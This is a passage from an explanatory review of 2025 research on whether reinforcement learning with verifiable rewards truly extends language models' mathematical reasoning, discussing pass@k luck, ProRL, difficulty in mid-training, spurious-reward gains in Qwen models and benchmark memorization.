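A model given many attempts is also more likely to be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if another language model judged its steps to be correct too. By that standard, the trained model they studied stayed ahead on AIME problems even with very many attempts. This is a serious objection to using pass@k on questions with short answers, though it depends on how well the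 judge spots faulty steps.

Longer and more varied training may also matter. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The range of problems it could solve tended to grow most where the original model was weakest, and did not grow on some mathematics tests.

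Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a plausible way to reconcile these findings. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve when the new problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but did little when the problems were already easy or far too hard. This fits how GRPO works, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. A model that occasionally solves a slightly harder problem can learn to solve it reliably, and then has some chance of solving problems at the next level of difficulty.

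In one well-known case, training apparently did little more than bring out a model's habit of writing code. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics. The model already had a habit of writing Python in its chain of thought without running it, and it tended to be right more often when it did so. During training, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards didn't produce similar gains in Llama models, which lacked the habit.

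Memorization could also explain this apparent evidence that code helps a model reason. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, so it had evidently seen many of them in training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have seen, only accurate rewards improved its performance.
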